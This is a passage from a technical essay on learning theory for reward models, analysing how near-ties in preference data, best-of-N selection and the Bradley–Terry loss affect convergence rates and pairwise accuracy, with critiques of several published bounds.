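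Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an example of how noisy such pairs can be. They sampled 600 responses from one small model to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs, leaving out pairs of identical responses. A large reward model's scores served as the true rewards. In one version of the experiment, they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of these labels contradicted the large model's ordering. Normally distributed reward gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.9 would give roughly that figure and put the preference probability between 40% and 60% for about 35% of pairs. The normal distribution is only an approximation, because the rewards were skewed on the four prompts they examined. The scale of the gaps also comes from the large reward model, and human annotators may be more or less consistent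 than its scores imply.

**Models of different strength.** Comparing a strong model with a weak one shifts the average gap away from zero. This reduces near-ties much less than one might expect, because each model's responses also vary in quality. The table uses normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 2.

| Average gap | Stronger model wins | Pairs between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
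| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 65% | 14% |
| 2 | 78% | 10% |
| 4 | 92% | 2% |

The exponent is 1 in every row and could change only if the two models' rewards stopped overlapping. Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, are consistent with this. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 106,000 comparisons among 55 models and found that the difference between the models' ratings barely affected how often users declared a draw. Draws were slightly rarer, by 4 to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences. A draw is an imperfect sign of a near-tie, since users may also choose it when both answers are useless.

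Draws depended more on the prompt. Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Any competent model can answer a very easy question, and two models often give the same answer to a factual question in slightly different words.

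A few near-duplicates can account for most of the pairs with preference probabilities very close to 50%. Suppose 90% of pairs have reward gaps with a standard deviation of 2, and the other 10% are near-duplicates with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding the near-duplicates raises the share of pairs with probabilities between 40% and 60% from 16% to 24%, but almost triples the share between 49% and 51%, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Aouad and colleagues removed identical texts, but that doesn't remove paraphrases.

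In this example a is still 1. It falls below 1 if the data include enough prompts with ever smaller differences in quality. Suppose the reward gaps for each prompt are normally distributed, and the share of prompts whose gaps have a standard deviation below s is proportional to s^b, with b less than 1. Then a = b for the data as a whole. I think this is a more likely cause of a small exponent than any unusual distribution of rewards within a single prompt, though nobody seems to have measured b.

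**A good and a bad generator.** Developers can also label pairs without annotators by having one generator produce good responses and another produce bad ones, then marking the good generator's response as preferred. Pukdee and colleagues showed that such data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the two responses are generated independently for each prompt. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the good generator and its probability under the bad one. A pair is a near-tie when either response is about equally likely to be the one from the good generator, regardless of how a reader would judge the two texts. If the good response is an edited version of the bad one, the two are not independent, so the Bradley–Terry formula may fail, and with it the link between reward gaps and the noise exponent.

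### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-N selection, developers sample N responses to a prompt and use the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst one or a random one of the others. With N = 2, both versions give an ordinary pair.

The number of near-ties depends heavily on how the rejected response is chosen. If it is the worst of N responses, it can be close to the best only if all N are close together. Each response beyond the first has a probability roughly proportional to t of falling into the same narrow window, so the exponent is N − 1. A randomly chosen rejected response is sometimes the second best, which can be close to the best wherever the others lie, so the exponent remains 1. The table assumes normally distributed rewards, scaled so that the gap between two random responses has a standard deviation of 2.

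| Pair | a | Pairs between 40% and 60% | Pairs between 49% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Best of 4 and a random other | 1 | 11% | 1.0% |
| Best of 16 and a random other | 1 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Best and worst of 3 | 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

These figures assume that responses are selected using their true rewards. In practice, the selection often uses a reward model's scores instead. If the model overrates one response and underrates another, the two can be selected as best and worst even though people like them equally. This brings the exponent back to 1, although near-ties may remain rare.

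Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied what a Bradley–Terry model learns when the selection is always correct. Their cleanest case pairs the best of N responses with an independent response from the same model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than a given response. In the learned reward, the gap between responses with shares F and F′ is

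N · log(F / F′) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

When no single response is common, the learned gap is close to (N − 1) · log(F/F′). Between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is about 0.6 with N = 2 and 8.8 with N = 16.

This growth doesn't make annotators more certain. Two responses that split people 51 to 49 still do so after training on best-of-16 data, even if the learned reward now puts them far apart. Like multiplying all rewards by a constant, the growth also leaves a unchanged. For two random responses from the model, the learned gap implies a win probability between 40% and 60% in 33% of cases with N = 2 and in 3% with N = 16, but a = 1 for both.

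A larger N also leaves few comparisons between mediocre responses, because the best of, say, 16 responses is almost always excellent. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, larger values of N gave better orderings when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as good, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. They found no such reversal with real prompts and a reward model as judge. In that experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, using a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses.

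Developers can also widen particular gaps by changing the model that generates the responses. In the formula, the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. For example, having many mediocre answers helps separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Pukdee and colleagues tried this on a safety dataset with N = 4. Accuracy improved when they sampled more low-scoring responses and fell substantially when they sampled more high-scoring ones.

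## Does the Bradley–Terry loss need low noise to learn fast?

The fast rates for classes with a finite VC dimension apply to a method that counts mispredicted labels. Developers train reward models by making the collected labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the **logistic loss**. If the learned reward gap in favour of the response the annotator chose is x, the loss on that label is

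log(1 + exp(−x))

A model with a low average loss has estimated the reward gaps well, while pairwise accuracy depends only on the signs of those gaps. The analysis therefore has two steps. The first is to determine how fast the **gap error** ε² shrinks, where ε² is the mean squared difference between the learned and true reward gaps. The second is to determine how much excess error a given gap error can cause. Near-ties do no harm in the first step, but in the second they can slow learning as much as they do with mistake counting.

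### Estimating gaps instead of counting mistakes

Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the average logistic loss is the same as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the learned win probabilities. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are equal. The rest of the loss comes from disagreement between annotators, which no model can remove, so the average divergence is the excess loss, called J below.

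The size of a mistake can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by excess loss or excess error. A pair with a win probability of 51% has a true gap of 0.04. A model that assigns it a gap of −0.04 misorders the pair, but its excess loss is only 0.0008. A pair with a win probability of 95% has a true gap of 2.94. A model that assigns it a gap of 1 orders the pair correctly, but its excess loss is 0.16, about 200 times as large.

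### Curvature in place of low noise

For a pair with win probability p, let q be the win probability that the learned gap implies. As the learned gap changes, the expected loss on the pair has slope q − p, which is zero at the true gap, and curvature

q(1 − q)

The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the learned gap, not on the true win probability p. At a given learned gap, the loss curves just as much for a near-tie as for a pair on which nearly everyone agrees. The curvature is largest, at 1/4, when the learned gap is zero.

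If no gap, learned or true, is larger than R in either direction, the curvature is at least

c = 1 / (exp(R) + exp(−R) + 2)

Moving a distance x away from the true gap then raises the expected loss by at least (c/2)·x² and at most x²/8. Averaging over pairs gives

(c/2) · ε² ≤ J ≤ ε²/8

The left-hand inequality follows from strong convexity, which means the curvature never falls below a fixed positive number. Pukdee and colleagues derive the same constant for rewards between −B and B, where R = 2B. In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) assume a two-sided bound of this kind for a general class of losses and verify that the logistic loss satisfies it.

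Strong convexity leads to a fast rate through the same luck calculation as for mistake counting. A rival reward function with excess loss J fits the training labels better than the true reward only if chance makes up for J. Changing a gap by x changes the loss on one label by at most |x|, so the difference in loss between the two reward functions has a variance of at most ε². Over n labels, chance typically moves the average difference by √(ε²/n) or less. Since ε² is at most 2J/c, the rival has a realistic chance only if

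J ≤ √(2J/(cn)), and therefore J ≤ 2/(cn)

When the loss counts mistakes, the variance is at most the misordering rate, and that rate is guaranteed to shrink with the excess error only if near-ties are limited. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss makes the variance shrink with the excess loss, whatever the win probabilities are.

Farrell and colleagues used an argument of this type, called localization, to prove convergence rates for deep neural networks trained with logistic loss. They restrict the size and smoothness of the function to be learned, but not how often probabilities lie near 50%. They acknowledge that their rate for fully connected networks is not the best possible. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains why and presents another method. Localization is essential for fast convergence. Pukdee and colleagues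 use the same curvature constant without localization, and their bound on the gap error falls only like n^(−1/2).

The simplest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. If the model is correct, standard maximum-likelihood theory puts the gap error for large n between

4d/n and d/(cn)

The lower end is reached when every pair is an exact tie. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the gap error is then 0.04. If every pair had a win probability of 95% or 5%, it would be 0.21, and at 99% or 1% it would be 1.0. Labels on a near-certain pair are almost always the same, so they barely distinguish a gap of 4.6 from a gap of 6. Near-ties are the most informative pairs for measuring gaps. (The clear pairs can tolerate larger errors, of course. An error of 1 doesn't reverse a gap of 4.6.)

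The weak point of this first step is the range of the rewards, because the curvature constant shrinks exponentially with the largest gap.

| Largest gap R | Win probability at that gap | Curvature c | 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 405 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The guarantee d/(cn) requires about 5,500 times as many labels when gaps range up to 10 as when all gaps are near zero. This is usually far too pessimistic, because the calculation gives every pair the curvature of the pair with the widest gap. For normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 2, the average curvature is 0.15, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

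However, best-of-N selection can reduce the loss's curvature enough to make the exact size of a reward gap much harder to estimate. When N rises from 2 to 16, the curvature at the learned gap between a 90th-percentile response and a median one falls from 0.23 to 0.00015, a factor of about 1,500.

### From gap error to excess error

A reward model misorders a pair only if its learned gap differs from the true reward gap Δ by at least |Δ|. Misordering the pair lowers expected accuracy by 2|δ|, where δ is the margin, and under the Bradley–Terry formula this is at most |Δ|/2. If the Tsybakov condition holds with noise exponent a, then the share of pairs with 0 < |Δ| ≤ t is also at most a constant times t^a, because small margins are about a quarter of the reward gap.

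Now choose any cut-off t and treat the pairs on either side of it separately.

- Pairs with a gap of at most t make up a share of order t^a, and misordering one costs at most t/2. Even if the model reverses all of them, they contribute at most about t^(1+a).
- If the model misorders a pair with a gap above t, its squared error on that pair is at least Δ², which is more than t·|Δ|. The cost, |Δ|/2, is therefore less than the squared error divided by 2t. Averaged over all pairs, these mistakes contribute at most ε²/(2t).

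Leaving out constants, the excess error is at most t^(1+a) + ε²/t. A small cut-off shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The two are equal when t^(2+a) = ε², which gives

excess error ≤ constant × (ε²)^((1+a)/(2+a))

The same split works for the misordering rate. The close pairs contribute at most t^a. Every misordered pair beyond the cut-off has a squared error above t², so such pairs make up at most a share ε²/t². The two terms balance at the same cut-off:

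misordering rate ≤ constant × (ε²)^(a/(2+a))

Under the Massart condition, the cut-off t can be a fixed number just below the smallest gap. No pairs then lie below t, so both measures are at most a constant times ε².

Audibert and Tsybakov prove a comparison lemma with the first of these exponents, stated for the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so this error is at most ε²/16 and the lemma also applies to the gap error. Combining the lemma with Tsybakov's relation between misordering rate and excess error gives the exponent a/(2+a), which matches the direct calculation.

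The table uses a gap error of 0.01 and sets all constants to one. At that error, learned gaps are typically off by 0.1, which shifts a win probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

| Noise exponent a | Excess error at ε² = 0.01 | Misordering rate at ε² = 0.01 | Excess error if ε² falls like 1/n | Misordering rate if ε² falls like 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 0.1 | no useful bound | n^(−1/2) | no useful bound |
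| 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.40 | n^(−3/5) | n^(−1/5) |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.22 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.10 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| infinite (Massart) | 0.01 | 0.01 | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |

The excess-error rates match those of the mistake-counting method. A correct Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards can estimate gaps at the fast rate on any mixture of pairs, but this argument guarantees a fast rate for pairwise accuracy only if near-ties are rare. The misordering rate is even more sensitive to near-ties. With a = 1, halving its bound takes eight times as many labels.

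These conversions are for the worst case, in which the gap error falls entirely on the closest pairs and is just large enough to reverse them. Suppose the true gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the gap error is 0.04. In the worst case, the model misorders every pair with a gap below 0.68, which is 27% of all pairs, and its excess error is 4.4 points. If the same gap error instead comes from normally distributed errors of similar size on all pairs, the excess error is 0.2 points.

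Audibert and Tsybakov have a stronger result for errors that are small everywhere. If no estimated win probability is off by more than e, the excess error is at most of order e^(1+a) and the misordering rate at most of order e^a. With a = 1, the excess error falls like e² instead of the 4/3 power of the typical error. A reward that is a weighted sum of a fixed number of bounded features can benefit, because accurate weights limit the error on every pair. If the features vary enough in the data for n labels to determine all the weights, e falls like n^(−1/2) and the excess error like 1/n, even though a is only 1. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, which can be accurate on average but far off on an unusual kind of prompt.

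For the same reason, Audibert and Tsybakov warn that the mean-squared version is unsuitable for finding the best rate of plug-in rules. With two inputs, a smoothness of 2 and a = 1, the squared error of the win probabilities falls like n^(−2/3). The conversion then gives a rate of n^(−4/9) for the excess error, which is slower than the best possible rate even if some kinds of pair can be extremely rare. The conversion formulas only give upper bounds on the error, so a real reward model may well do better.

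### When the gap error stops shrinking fast

The 1/n rate for the gap error relies on a correct model. If no reward in the class reproduces the win probabilities, training converges to the closest fit in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and more labels cannot remove the remaining difference. The general bound of Pukdee and colleagues accounts for this difference by adding the mean squared error of the best fit's win probabilities, divided by c². Because c is small when rewards have a wide range, even a modest misfit can then allow a large gap error.

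Pukdee and colleagues also tested this in a simulation. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, without changing the closest-fitting reward. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to the closest-fitting one with both the original and the altered probabilities. The learned win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the original case and 6.6 points in the altered case.

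A wrong model can also make the loss favour the worse ordering. Suppose the reward is a single weight times the length of the response. In 90% of pairs, the first response is one sentence longer and wins with probability 60%. In the other 10%, it is ten sentences longer, mostly padding, and wins with probability 5%. A positive weight orders only the first group correctly and has an excess error of 9 points, while a negative weight orders only the second group correctly and has an excess error of 18 points. The logistic loss is still lowest at a negative weight, because each pair with a ten-sentence difference has ten times the influence on the slope of the loss. With enough labels, choosing the weight that makes the fewest mistakes would give the better ordering, but minimising the logistic loss would still give the worse one.

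It also matters whether the class of rewards is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two members is also a member. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not. A non-convex class does no harm if it contains the true reward. If it doesn't, two very different rewards can fit almost equally well, and near-ties become a problem again. Suppose a class contains only two rewards, which assign every pair a gap of +1 and −1 respectively, and the true win probability is always 51%. Their losses on each label differ by exactly 1, but the better reward's loss is lower by only 0.02 on average. It takes about 2,500 labels for this lead to grow as large as the typical effect of luck, just as it would when counting mistakes. A convex class would also contain the rewards in between, including the one with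 the true gap of 0.04.

Training a neural network can also stop short of the lowest loss, because the loss is convex in the reward gaps but not in the network's weights. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that the excess loss is no larger than the statistical error bound they want to prove.

Finally, the curvature argument fails if gaps have no upper limit, since c is then zero. When best-of-N selection is always correct, the chosen response always has the higher true reward. Its win probability is then 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap, so widening every gap in the right direction always lowers the loss. Pukdee and colleagues, who study such data, point out that the learned gaps can grow without limit if the class is unbounded, and their convergence results assume a bounded one.

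Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2023), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, worked out how much unbounded gaps slow learning. They assume only that the probability of a label varies smoothly with the d inputs, with smoothness β, and allow it to reach 0 or 1. The best possible rate for the excess loss is then n^(−β/(β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. If the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, excess loss and squared error are equivalent up to constants, and the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With β = 2 and d = 2, these rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/3). Without a limit on near-ties, converting excess loss to excess error requires taking a square root, so the rates become n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/3).

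An infinite gap is harmless for the ordering itself. A model that assigns a gap of 5 to a pair on which everyone agrees has an infinite gap error there but makes no mistake. For pairwise accuracy, it is therefore better to skip the gaps and work with win probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean squared error of the learned win probabilities is at most J/2 for any range of rewards. Audibert and Tsybakov's lemma then gives

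excess error ≤ constant × J^((1+a)/(2+a))

with no curvature constant. A wide range of rewards can still slow the decline of J, but it does not make the conversion to excess error any worse.

### Pairs with an almost certain winner

Instead of forbidding large gaps, Sun and colleagues limit how often they occur. Their condition requires that, for some constant C, some exponent γ ≥ 0 and every t between 0 and 1,

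share of pairs in which the first response has a win probability of at most t is at most C · t^γ

and likewise for the second response. They write α for γ, the letter that Audibert and Tsybakov use for the noise exponent, and the two conditions look alike. But the Tsybakov condition limits pairs near 50%, while this one limits pairs near 0 and 100%. Sun and colleagues note that a constant reward satisfies their condition for any γ, although every pair is then an exact tie. At the other extreme, if annotators are unanimous on a fixed share of pairs, as they might be about right and wrong answers to a maths problem, the condition holds only for γ = 0, where it excludes nothing.

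Both conditions can hold at once. When win probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a and γ are both 1. Normally distributed gaps also have a = 1. They satisfy Sun and colleagues' condition for every γ because very large gaps are so rare.

For γ between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess loss shrinks, up to logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, like

n^(−(1+γ)β/((1+γ)β+d))

(They cap the loss from any single pair so one overconfident prediction can't make it infinite.) With γ = 0, this is the rate Zhang and colleagues found for unbounded gaps. With γ = 1, it is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the same as for bounded gaps. So a model doesn't need a hard limit on its rewards to learn win probabilities at the faster rate, as long as near-certain pairs are rare enough.

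Recovering the rewards themselves is harder. A small error in a win probability p, divided by p(1 − p), gives the resulting error in the reward gap. An error of one percentage point therefore changes the gap by about 0.04 when p is 50%, but by about 1 when p is 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses whose rewards are relatively close, which is almost the opposite of what the Massart condition would suggest.

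The same paper also contains an argument for wider gaps. Sun and colleagues calculated how often a label matches the true ordering when rewards are normally distributed. The table adds the shares of near-ties and near-certain pairs for the same distributions.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Labels matching the true order | Pairs between 49% and 51% | Pairs above 99% or below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
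| 1.4 | 67% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 73% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2.8 | 78% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 84% | 0.7% | 30% |

They recommend comparing responses to different prompts partly because this tends to widen the gaps, which makes labels more reliable. As the standard deviation of the gaps rises from 1.4 to 4.5, near-ties become only about a third as common, while near-certain pairs go from almost none to nearly a third of the data. This is probably a good trade for someone who only needs the right order, since near-certain pairs are hard to misorder, but a worse one for someone who needs the size of the gaps, because close pairs provide most of that information.

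## What has been proved for reward models?

The conversion from gap error to excess error holds for any learned reward, regardless of how it was trained. A full guarantee also needs a proof that the gap error shrinks as labels accumulate. Luo and colleagues prove both parts for neural networks trained on comparisons. Their theorem, which bounds regret instead of excess error, is the most direct link between reward models and near-ties.

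### A condition on the best response

Luo and colleagues assume a finite list of possible responses, the same for every prompt. Their margin condition compares the best response to a prompt with each alternative. For some constant C, some α between 0 and 1, every alternative and every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of prompts on which the best response beats the alternative with probability at most 1/2 + t is at most C · t^(α/(1−α))

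Their α corresponds to a noise exponent of a = α/(1−α), so α = 1/2 means a = 1, and the condition approaches Massart's as α approaches 1.

The condition counts prompts rather than pairs of responses, and it involves only comparisons with the best response. This makes it suitable for analyzing regret, because near-ties among the other responses hardly affect regret.

The condition also doesn't depend on which pairs annotators labelled. α describes the true rewards and the mix of prompts, so collecting only clear pairs would not change it, although Luo and colleagues attribute the better bound to high-quality comparison data. The choice of pairs affects the bound through a separate coverage assumption, which requires the comparisons to connect all responses well. In one of their examples, annotators compare response 1 with 2 and response 2 with 3 many times each, but response 3 with 4 only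 once. The constant in the error bound then grows in proportion to the number of labels, so adding labels never improves the guarantee.

Let S be the squared difference between learned and true reward, summed over all responses and averaged over prompts. (Rewards are shifted to add up to zero for each prompt. With a fixed number of responses and equally frequent comparisons, S is proportional to the gap error.) Luo and colleagues prove that

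regret ≤ constant × S^(1/(3−2α))

and, without the margin condition, that regret is at most a constant times S^(1/3). For a true reward of smoothness β with d inputs, they then show that a suitably sized network trained on N labels has a regret of at most order

N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α)))

up to logarithmic factors.

### The proof in steps

The proof of the regret bound starts with a cut-off t, which divides the prompts into those whose best response leads the runner-up by at most t and those where the lead is larger.

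- On the close prompts, regret is at most t. By the margin condition, these prompts make up a share of order t^a, so they contribute at most about t^(1+a).
- On a clear prompt, the learned reward picks the right response if its errors on all responses add up to less than t, because such errors can't close a gap wider than t.
- The remaining prompts are clear, but the errors on them add up to at least t. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most a constant times S/t². Luo and colleagues bound the regret on each by the largest possible reward, which is a constant.

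The total is about t^(1+a) + S/t². The two terms balance when t^(3+a) = S, and the result is S^((1+a)/(3+a)), which equals S^(1/(3−2α)).

The first step is correct as written only for two responses. With three, the runner-up can be close to the best response while the learned reward is highest for the third, which may be far worse. Separating prompts by their regret fixes this. A prompt with regret above t must have errors that add up to more than t, so it belongs in the last step, and the rate stays the same.

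To bound S, Luo and colleagues first bound the excess loss, which has one part due to chance in the labels and another due to the network's limited ability to represent the true reward. A larger network increases the first part and reduces the second, so they choose the depth that balances the two. They then use the curvature of the loss and the coverage assumption to show that S is at most of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), again up to logarithmic factors.

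### A simpler bound does as well when a is 1

Without any margin condition, an exponent of 1/2 follows in two lines. Suppose the learned reward picks response c although b is best. It must score c at least as high as b, so the regret can't exceed its error on b plus its error on c. Averaged over prompts, this gives

regret ≤ √(2S)

For S = 0.0001, the bound is 0.014. The cube-root bound gives 0.046 even with its constant set to one.

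Bounding the regret on clear prompts by a constant is also looser than necessary. When a mistake on a clear prompt causes regret greater than t, that regret is at most the squared error divided by t. The same split used for excess error then gives the bound S^(1/(2−α)).

| α | a | Exponent of S in Luo and colleagues' bound | Exponent with no margin condition | Exponent with the sharper split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
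| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Luo and colleagues' bound therefore improves on the unconditional exponent only if a is greater than 1. Their worked example has two responses, and the better one's win probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. This gives α = 1/2, where the margin condition yields no improvement over the two-line argument. With the sharper split, the condition does improve the exponent. The idea behind the theorem still holds, but the published exponent understates how much clear winners help and overstates how much near-ties hurt.

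### "Faster" but never fast

The bound on S also makes the proved rate slower. To account for chance, Luo and colleagues bound the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average loss on the training labels and the expected loss. This uniform bound covers networks far from the true reward, where chance has the most effect, and it shrinks like N^(−1/2) even for a class of fixed size. Localization would avoid this, but the proof doesn't use it. The proof also bounds the loss from imperfect representation by the distance to the true reward, although near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

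As a result, S falls no faster than N^(−1/2) in their theorem, however smooth the reward. The exponent in the regret bound is at most 1, so that bound can't fall faster than N^(−1/2) either, which is the slow rate. Luo and colleagues call the rate with a margin condition "faster" only relative to their own bound without one.

If the reward has smoothness 2 and ten inputs, S falls like N^(−1/7). The table shows the factor by which the number of labels must grow to halve each argument's bound on regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column uses N^(−2/7), the best possible rate for the squared error when gaps are bounded.

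| α | Luo and colleagues | With the sharper split | With the sharper split and the best rate for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^21, about 2.1 million | 2^14, about 16,000 | 2^7 = 128 |
| 1/2 | 2^14, about 16,000 | about 1,400 | about 38 |
| 1 | 2^7 = 128 | 128 | about 11 |

At α = 0, changing the proof reduces the requirement by a factor of about 16,000, the same reduction as going from no margin condition to a hard margin in the original theorem. These figures are all upper bounds, so they are not forecasts for a real reward model.

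The theorem's networks are also much larger than any in use. For smoothness 2, ten inputs and 16,384 labels, its formulas give a network about 48,000 layers deep and about a million units wide. In the simulations on label quality, Luo and colleagues used networks with a depth of 4 and a width of 64. With 1,000 inputs, still fewer than language models typically use to represent a text, halving the bound would take 2^502 times as many labels even at α = 1. A useful guarantee for text would have to rely on some simpler structure in the data, which this theorem doesn't assume.

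### What the simulation tests

Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous labels. Each artificial prompt was ten random numbers and had two possible responses. The reward gap between the responses was a wave-shaped function of the prompt, with values between −4 and 4. They trained on 16,384 comparisons and repeated each experiment 50 times. They replaced the win probabilities of between 10% and 80% of the comparisons in the training and validation data with random values between 40% and 60%, but left the test data unchanged.

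Regret rose and varied more from run to run as more probabilities were replaced. The same pattern appeared with two other reward functions, and with Thurstone's formula, which uses a normal curve, in place of the Bradley–Terry formula.

The simulation shows that a network learns less from a fixed number of labels when many of them are almost random. It doesn't test the margin condition, because the new probabilities are unrelated to the true rewards and so fall on the wrong side of 50% half the time. Misordering a natural near-tie loses little reward, but in the simulation a pair whose true rewards differ by 4 could get a win probability of 48%, and misordering it would still lose 4.

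The manipulation doesn't change the noise exponent either, assuming Luo and colleagues picked the altered comparisons at random. Nothing in the network's input marks which comparisons were altered, so it learns from a weighted average of the real win probability and 50%. With 80% altered, a win probability of 95% becomes 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. Every margin shrinks to a fifth of its size. This increases the constant C but doesn't change a, and with enough labels the network would still learn the right ordering. Luo and colleagues used one sample size. A direct test would vary how often the true rewards of the two responses are close, and would measure regret at several sample sizes to see whether the slope changes.

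### Does open-ended text have a clear winner?

A multiple-choice question can have one clearly best answer, but the best reply to a request for an email has countless near-copies, such as the same text with one comma removed. If every text counts as a separate response, almost every prompt has an alternative that readers can barely distinguish from the best response, and a is close to 0. The condition applies to each alternative separately, so the chance that at least one is close to the best can be as large as the sum of their individual chances. The coverage constant also grows at least in proportion to the number of responses, which makes the bound useless for a list of all possible texts.

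The regret needn't be large in this case, because choosing a near-copy of the best email loses almost nothing. The condition still classes that harmless near-copy as a hard case. It also counts exact ties for first place, so a maths problem with many equally good correct solutions violates it, even though choosing any of them causes no regret. Audibert and Tsybakov's convention of leaving out exact ties would fix that case. Handling paraphrases would require treating texts that readers consider equivalent as one response.

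A more realistic version considers only a few candidates that a model has generated. If rewards are normally distributed and the gap between two random responses has a standard deviation of 2, the best of N candidates beats the second best with a probability of less than 60% on the following share of prompts:

| Candidates N | Prompts with a near-tie for first place |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 27% |
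| 16 | 41% |
| 100 | 53% |

More candidates mean more close contests at the top. The exponent is 1 in every row.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a much stronger result by assuming a hard gap, meaning that on every prompt the true reward of the best response exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed amount. If every reward function in the class has such a gap, and the class is compact and contains the true reward, then regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Halving the regret therefore takes a fixed number of additional labels rather than multiplying the number of labels. This agrees with Audibert and Tsybakov's exponential rate for plug-in rules under the Massart condition.

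Kang defends the gap for language models by arguing that responses are discrete sequences of tokens and that users may not notice very small differences. The gap is supposed to separate the responses that the original model can produce, but those include the near-copies, because a language model gives some probability to every sequence unless developers cut off unlikely tokens. If users can't tell two texts apart, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, so there is no gap between them.

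A deeper problem is that the gap must hold for every reward in the class. Suppose two rewards disagree about the best response to some prompts, and one can be changed gradually into the other without leaving the class, as in a linear model or a network whose weights can take any value within a range. Some reward along the way must then score the two responses equally, which violates the condition. A class connected in this way can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its rewards already agree on the best response to practically every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is informative for classes made of separate pieces, such as a short list of candidate rewards.

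The exponential decay can also take a very large number of labels to start. Its rate depends on the smallest excess loss among the reward functions in the class that pick a wrong response. If rewards lie between −2 and 2 and that smallest excess loss is 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 28 million labels.

Kang's simulation illustrates how hard the gap requirement is to meet. It used 20,000 prompts and only six responses, and the script generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, which first happened on the 47th problem. On that problem, an exponential curve fit the fall in regret over the first 1,000 comparisons better than a 1/n curve did, explaining 88% of the variation in log regret compared with 66%. Kang notes that the fitted class doesn't satisfy the gap condition, since it includes a reward that ties all six responses. Regret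 can evidently fall quickly when the true reward has clear winners, even where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Ordering pairs, and which pairs are connected

Pukdee and colleagues bound the share of pairs that a Bradley–Terry model orders correctly, so they need no assumption about a single best response. For any cut-off k, with high probability,

share ordered correctly ≥ share of pairs with |Δ| ≥ k − constant × K / (k² · λ)

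K measures the complexity of the class relative to the number of labels, and typically falls like n^(−1/2). λ measures the connectivity between the training pairs and the pairs used for testing. For any two rewards in the class, we can divide the mean squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs by the variance of their difference on the test responses. λ is the smallest such ratio. If the test includes poems but no training pair does, two rewards can differ on poems and agree on all the training data, so λ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. When the class lets each item's reward be chosen freely, λ amounts to the quantity in Luo and colleagues' coverage assumption.

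The proof splits the pairs at a cut-off k, as the conversion from gap error to misordering rate does. It counts every pair with a gap below k as misordered, then uses Markov's inequality to bound how many of the remaining pairs can have a gap error of k or more.

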